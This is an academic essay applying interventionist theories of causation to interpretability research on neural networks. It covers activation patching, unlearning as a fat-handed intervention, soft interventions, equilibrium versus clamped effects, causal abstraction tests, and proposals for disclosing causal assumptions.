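Activation patching meets all four conditions if X is the activation itself. The researcher's code overwrites the activation, cutting off its usual causes, and changes nothing else directly. The researcher compares two runs on the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't produce a spurious effect. Earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer keep their values. Later activations change, but condition 4 allows this because they lie between the patched activation and the output.

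Self-repair therefore affects which causal claim an ablation supports, but it doesn't invalidate the ablation. Woodward separates total from direct causes, much as the Hydra researchers separated total from direct effects. If X affects Y along two routes that cancel exactly, X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause. In Woodward's genetics example, one group of genes takes over when another stops working, and a geneticist can test each group by varying it while keeping the other inactive. Gong and colleagues similarly combined interventions when they removed the name movers and froze the backup heads.

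The four conditions don't specify which value to give X, so setting a neuron to zero counts as an intervention even if the neuron is never zero on real text. The result correctly shows the effect of setting the neuron to zero, but it may be a poor guide to what the neuron does at its usual values.

A harder problem arises when the researcher wants to change a concept that the activation supposedly carries, such as which landmark the prompt is about. Imagine an activation made up of two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is 1 on the Louvre prompt and −1 on the Colosseum prompt, but no later layer uses it. The second, b, is 0 on both prompts, but if it were 1, later layers would answer "Paris". A researcher looking for a "landmark direction" settles on the diagonal between a and b, and copies only the component along that diagonal from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. The two runs differ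 by (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, and the model answers "Paris". Copying both numbers in full would have left b at 0 and the answer unchanged. The patch along the diagonal is a proper intervention on the pair of numbers, but as an intervention on the landmark information it violates condition 2, because it affects the output through b, which normally carries no landmark information.

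Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching can produce such illusions in real models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that patching what looked like the right direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give three requirements for claiming that an activation represents a feature. It must carry information about the feature, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the feature. In the example, a carries the information and b influences the answer, but neither does both. A probe would find a and an ablation study might find b, so using the two methods separately could seem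 to confirm a representation that doesn't exist.

### Why unlearning is fat-handed

Let X be a model's stored knowledge of a fact, and Y its answers to questions about that fact. Fine-tuning the model to unlearn the fact can break conditions 2, 3 and 4. The optimiser changes whichever weights lower the loss, and the loss depends on the answers, so it may leave the stored fact intact and change later weights so that they suppress the answer, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest. Every update also depends on the current values of many other weights, which affect the answer independently of the stored fact.

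Philosophers call a manipulation "fat-handed" if it changes several causes at once. Training a model to stop giving an answer can be fat-handed even with a retain set, which limits the side effects on other answers but not the ways the optimiser can remove this one. Because the researcher trains until the answer disappears, its disappearance isn't evidence that training changed the stored fact rather than something else.

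Newton's theory predicts what would happen if the moon were manipulated cleanly, even though nobody can do this. No comparable theory of training predicts how a language model would behave if it lost a single fact and nothing else changed. Researchers have to rely on experiments, such as comparing the model with a model that was never trained on that fact.

Unlearning can still be a clean intervention on the training objective. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two copies of a model identically, except that only one copy's objective includes the forget term. The researcher alone decides whether to include that term, so the difference in the copies' answers is its effect. Data filtering is likewise a clean intervention on the training text. Rathi and Radford's conclusion that filtering out medical text lowers scores on medical exams is therefore as secure as a causal claim from an ablation.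 Using either method to support a claim about something inside the network requires further assumptions.

Even a claim about the training text may need a control. In the HAPAX experiment, the control was a model trained with random tokens left out, which played the same role as a placebo in a drug trial.

### Soft interventions

Taken literally, condition 1 excludes much of the evidence from training, whether or not the manipulation is fat-handed. Chen and colleagues' penalty reduced syntactic attention in BERT but didn't set it to a fixed value, so the training text and the starting weights still influenced how much of it developed. Social scientists also often cannot take full control of a variable, as Eberhardt points out in *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables*.

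Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, defend a weaker kind of manipulation, the soft intervention, which changes how X depends on its causes without cutting them off. A hard intervention determines X by itself. Assigning people's incomes at random would be a hard intervention. Giving some of them an extra $10,000 a year would be a soft one, because their total income would still depend on their education and background. Ablating a head is a hard intervention. Adding a persona vector is soft, since the steered activation still varies with the prompt. The penalty on syntactic attention is also soft, provided that it acts on nothing else.

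Some variables may allow only soft interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell's argument that nobody can make a person's belief independent of that person's other beliefs and experiences. Someone whose belief was changed in this way might no longer be the same person. A skill that draws on most of a network might pose a similar problem.

Soft interventions can be just as informative as hard ones. Eberhardt and Scheines calculated how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to discover all the causal links among N variables:

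| Interventions | One variable at a time | Several variables at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Soft | N − 1 | 1 |

For eight variables, a researcher who can manipulate several at once needs up to four experiments with hard interventions but only one with soft interventions, because soft interventions leave every causal link in place. However, the statistical tests then need more data, and soft interventions don't protect against hidden common causes. In BERT, for example, the amount of text seen so far could increase both syntactic attention and grammatical ability. A correlation between the two would then be weak evidence that one causes the other, even among penalised models.

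Comparing different penalty strengths avoids this problem. The researcher chooses the strength, so no hidden cause influences it. If a stronger penalty worsens the model's grammar, and can do so only by reducing syntactic attention, then syntactic attention affects grammar. Eberhardt and Scheines show that this reasoning works for two variables with a hidden common cause, and note that it resembles the instrumental variables method in economics.

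By definition, a soft intervention acts only on X, and Eberhardt and Scheines exclude fat-handed interventions from their results. The idea of a soft intervention therefore answers the objection that Chen and colleagues never fixed syntactic attention at a value, but not the objection that their penalty also weakened attention to adjacent words.

A causal relation may still exist when Woodward's conditions aren't met. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt constructs a causal relation for which no intervention meets the usual standard, and argues that every repair gives up something that made the interventionist account attractive. For most experiments on networks, though, the practical difficulty is finding a manipulation that acts on only one thing.

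### Whether a capability is a variable

If having the capability to multiply simply means getting multiplications right, saying that unlearning removed the capability doesn't explain why a model fails at multiplication. Losing the capability and failing are then the same event under two descriptions, so one can't cause the other.

Woodward rules out such cases with a condition he calls independent fixability. Logic and definitions must allow each variable in a causal model to be set to any of its values, whatever values the other variables have. A capability defined as a test score fails this condition, since no system could have the capability and score zero. In a related case Woodward discusses, general relativity connects the distribution of matter and energy with the geometry of spacetime by a law. But nobody can specify the distribution without referring to the geometry, so the connection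 is arguably not causal.

One reply is to identify the capability with something inside the network. In Example B, v stands for stored knowledge and u for the route to the output. The model can have v = 1.41 and still output zero, so v and the output are independently fixable when u can vary. "The answer disappeared because training reduced v" is then a real explanation, and it may be false. But this reply requires finding the equivalent of v in a real network, which researchers have rarely managed outside small models and planted facts.

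Another reply defines a capability by what a model can do across many conditions, including with different prompts or after a little further training, so a model can have the capability and still fail a particular test. Saying that a model has lost a capability is then useful because it predicts how the model will do on other tests. But it doesn't explain the results of those tests until someone finds what those results have in common inside the network.

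A deeper objection is that condition 4 seems to require changing a capability while holding all the weights fixed, because the weights also cause the answers. Nobody can do this, since a model's capabilities depend entirely on its weights once its architecture and the way it is run are given. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner raised the same objection about mental causes. If a decision depends entirely on the state of the brain, no manipulation can change the decision and leave the brain as it was. Woodward replied that an experimenter shouldn't have to hold fixed the things that make up the variable under study. Baumgartner objected that, with the conditions relaxed in this way, no experiment could distinguish a decision that causes behaviour from one that merely accompanies the brain activity that causes the behaviour.

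Researchers who study networks can accept Woodward's reply without settling the metaphysics, provided that different ways of changing the capability have the same effect. According to Woodward's encyclopedia entry, "If X had this value, Y would have that value" is true only if every intervention that gives X this value has that result. Total cholesterol is a well-known problem case because it is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol with different relations to heart disease, so the effect of lowering the total depends on which kinds are lowered.

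A capability measured by a test score can be ambiguous in the same way. In Example B, the output is about zero whether the route is closed or the model was never trained, but the model with the closed route keeps its stored v and learns the task twelve times as fast. So whether a model without the capability relearns it slowly depends on how the capability was removed. Replacing the single variable with two, one for stored knowledge and one for its use, removes the ambiguity.

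### Clamping a variable or letting it settle

Many effects change over time, as the recovery of the finches' songs showed. Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon (1994) studied this with a bathtub, an example that Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, analyse in detail. Water runs in at a constant rate and leaves through a drain. If pressure and outflow adjust immediately, which simplifies the original slightly, the equations are

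rate of change of level = inflow − outflow

pressure = gravity × level

outflow = drain size × pressure

Inflow starts at 6, and gravity and drain size start at 1. The water in the tub settles at level 6. Then someone doubles the size of the drain.

| | Water level | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 6 |
| Just after the change | 6 | 12 |
| After the level has settled | 3 | 6 |
| If someone keeps the level at 6 | 6 | 12 |

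Widening the drain raises the outflow only briefly, because the water level falls and reduces the pressure until the outflow equals the inflow again. The level then stays lower. If someone holds the level fixed by pouring in more water, the higher outflow lasts as long as they keep pouring.

Iwasaki and Simon asked what causal order such a system has once it has settled and outflow must equal inflow. Under Simon's method for ordering equations, the inflow therefore determines the outflow, the outflow and drain size determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the level. This is almost the reverse of the order while the tub is filling, when the level determines the pressure and the pressure determines the outflow.

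Using the settled order to predict the effects of interventions can give wrong answers. The water level comes last in that order, which implies that holding the level at 8 changes nothing else, but doing so raises the pressure and the outflow to 8. Denver Dash (2005) showed more generally that intervening on a model of the settled system can give a different answer from intervening on the changing system and then letting it settle. On the usual understanding of a manipulation, a researcher should intervene before the system settles.

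Blom and colleagues trace the confusion to graphs that show only variables. For some systems, no such graph can unambiguously represent both the statistical independences and the effects of interventions, because those effects depend on which equation an intervention changes. Holding the level at 8 replaces the equation for the change in level, but a graph without equations doesn't show that this equation determines the outflow in the settled system. Blom and colleagues therefore use two graphs. One contains only variables and shows which are statistically independent. The other also contains the equations and shows the effects of changing an equation. They argue that keeping the two graphs separate helps people interpret Iwasaki and Simon's results, and Dash's, more accurately.

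Their example of changing an equation is moving the tub to the moon. The pressure must still be 6 for the outflow to match the inflow, so with a sixth of the gravity, the water has to rise to about 36. The other variables end up at their original values.

*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) summarises Naftali Weinberger's (2023) result that a system can come to rest with a different causal order depending on whether someone clamps a variable or lets it settle. Both orders follow from the same underlying equations. The last two rows of the table therefore don't conflict, but "the effect of drain size on outflow" has no single value until someone specifies whether the water level is clamped or allowed to settle.

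### Activations and weights

This work on settling systems deals with bathtubs, springs, animal populations and tumours. The papers don't extend it to activations and weights, and the extension works only in part.

Removing the input x1 in Example A raises the error until further training increases the other weight, w2. The error behaves like the outflow, which changes only briefly, and w2 behaves like the water level, which changes permanently. Ablation corresponds to measuring with the level clamped, and retraining corresponds to measuring after the level has settled. The two methods hold different things fixed, so neither corrects the other.

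The analogy fails where the theory requires a single equilibrium. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) calls a system stable if it has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting state. Weights on springs with friction meet this definition, but a standard model of wolves and rabbits does not, because the two populations keep rising and falling in cycles. Blom and colleagues also assume a unique equilibrium before and after the intervention.

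Training can end at different weights depending on where it starts. In Example A, any two weights that add up to 2 give an error of zero. Suppose a researcher removes x1, trains until the weights are 1 and 2, and then restores x1. The output is now 3x, so further training lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach 0.5 and 1.5. The error is zero again, but the model is different, and zeroing x1 now raises the error by 0.25 instead of 1. In the bathtub, by contrast, restoring the old drain would have brought the level back to exactly 6.

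Temporarily removing a capability during training can permanently affect a model, even after its performance has fully recovered. In practice, developers usually stop training when they run out of compute or time, before the weights have settled, so theorems about equilibrium can't predict which model will result.

Steele and colleagues' own distinction applies more easily. They separate interventions on the *states* of a system from interventions on its *parameters*, which govern how the states change. In one example, a treatment on day 10 removes 60% of a simulated tumour. The tumour then grows as the untreated one did ten days earlier, and approaches the same final size. A trial would find a large effect soon after treatment but almost none if it waited long enough to measure. Reducing the maximum size that the surroundings can support changes a parameter, and so changes how the tumour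 grows from then on.

Steele and colleagues propose a stricter test for effects on a system's dynamics. An intervention has no such effect if the system could have followed the same later course without it, from a different starting state or at a different time. Removing part of the tumour affects its size by the usual definition but fails this test.

Whether weights are states or parameters depends on the timescale. According to Steele and colleagues, a variable that influences a system without being influenced by it acts as a parameter. During a single run, nothing the network computes changes its weights, so they are parameters and the activations are states. During training, the activations help determine how the weights change, so the weights become states, and the parameters are the data, the objective and the architecture.

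On this view, editing weights and then resuming ordinary training is like removing part of the tumour, while changing what the loss rewards is like changing the tumour's surroundings. Şahin and colleagues found that induction heads grew back in larger numbers after their weights were replaced with random ones, but that far fewer formed when the loss stopped rewarding copying. These results fit the distinction, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

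The rule is not strict, because a change of state can last if it moves the system to another resting point. Steele and colleagues allow for this, and it happens with the weights of 0.5 and 1.5 in Example A. A temporary parameter change can also have lasting effects. After long suppression, BERT didn't form its usual syntactic attention in later training, even though the objective was back to normal. It may have settled at another resting point, or it may only have needed more time.

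### Testing a claim about an algorithm

Researchers often claim that a network follows a particular procedure, which is a stronger claim than that one of its components affects an output. In *Causal Abstraction*, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a way to test such claims. On their account, a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one if interventions on the two have matching results.

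Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then replaces the activation thought to hold S in the first run with its value from the second. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it does, the claim has passed one test. The proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the claim describes the network's computation.

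This test is more demanding than ordinary patching because the patch must change the answer in the way the proposed variable would in each new combination, not just change it. An activation that merely disturbed the addition would rarely produce the specific wrong answer predicted.

Interventions that replace whole neurons can't isolate the many concepts that don't have neurons of their own. *Causal Abstraction* therefore extends the theory to manipulations that edit what a neuron already computes instead of replacing it, such as changing an activation's component along one direction while keeping the rest. Some families of edits are modular in the required sense and work like hard interventions on a new set of variables. The paper presents the theory as promising for networks because researchers can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

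The addition test describes a network with one particular set of weights. A perfect match would show that this network computes S, but not that training had to produce a network that computes S, since another run might have produced one that adds the last two numbers first.

### Matching causal claims to evidence

Two position papers from 2026 call for more careful causal language in interpretability research. Joshi and colleagues base their proposal on Pearl's hierarchy, which sorts causal questions into three levels, and illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

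| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | For this prompt, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this run |

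Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support claims at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues find this overreach in several common methods.

Even the right kind of evidence may fit several hypotheses. Magnetised and unmagnetised iron filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a model that has lost a fact and a model that suppresses it may answer every question identically, but a relearning test with a suitable reference may distinguish them.

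Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for activations, because a researcher can rerun the same model on the same prompt and change one value. They accept this for a single run in their own example. The difficulty is in extending the result to other prompts, or from an activation to a concept. For training, the counterfactual question is whether this particular BERT would have learned grammar without its syntactic heads. Answering it requires a second training run from the same seed and a way to remove only those heads. The run is expensive for large models, and there may be no way to remove those heads without changing anything else.

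Lin and Liu want papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. A paper would say whether its claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if one were false. For activation patching, the three assumptions they list are that the tested components cover all the causal routes, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest.

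That list is too strict for some claims. Under Woodward's account, a researcher can say that a head has a certain total effect even if patching activates a backup, because the backup's response is part of that effect. The assumption about dormant circuits matters when the claim is about what the head contributes by itself. The assumptions a paper should disclose therefore depend on what it claims.

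Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to support their case, and none had a section on such assumptions. Eight of the ten fully or partly treated a success measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person rated them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Two people rated a second sample of 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed assumptions stated in the main text. They agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the sample.

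The proposal doesn't depend on those figures, and it would be especially useful for experiments that change training. For the BERT experiment, researchers might disclose that the penalty is a soft intervention on syntactic attention, and that the conclusion assumes the penalty affects grammar only through that attention. The control penalty on unrelated words would test that assumption. If it harmed grammar just as much, the experiment would still show that the original penalty harms grammar, but not that it does so through syntactic attention.
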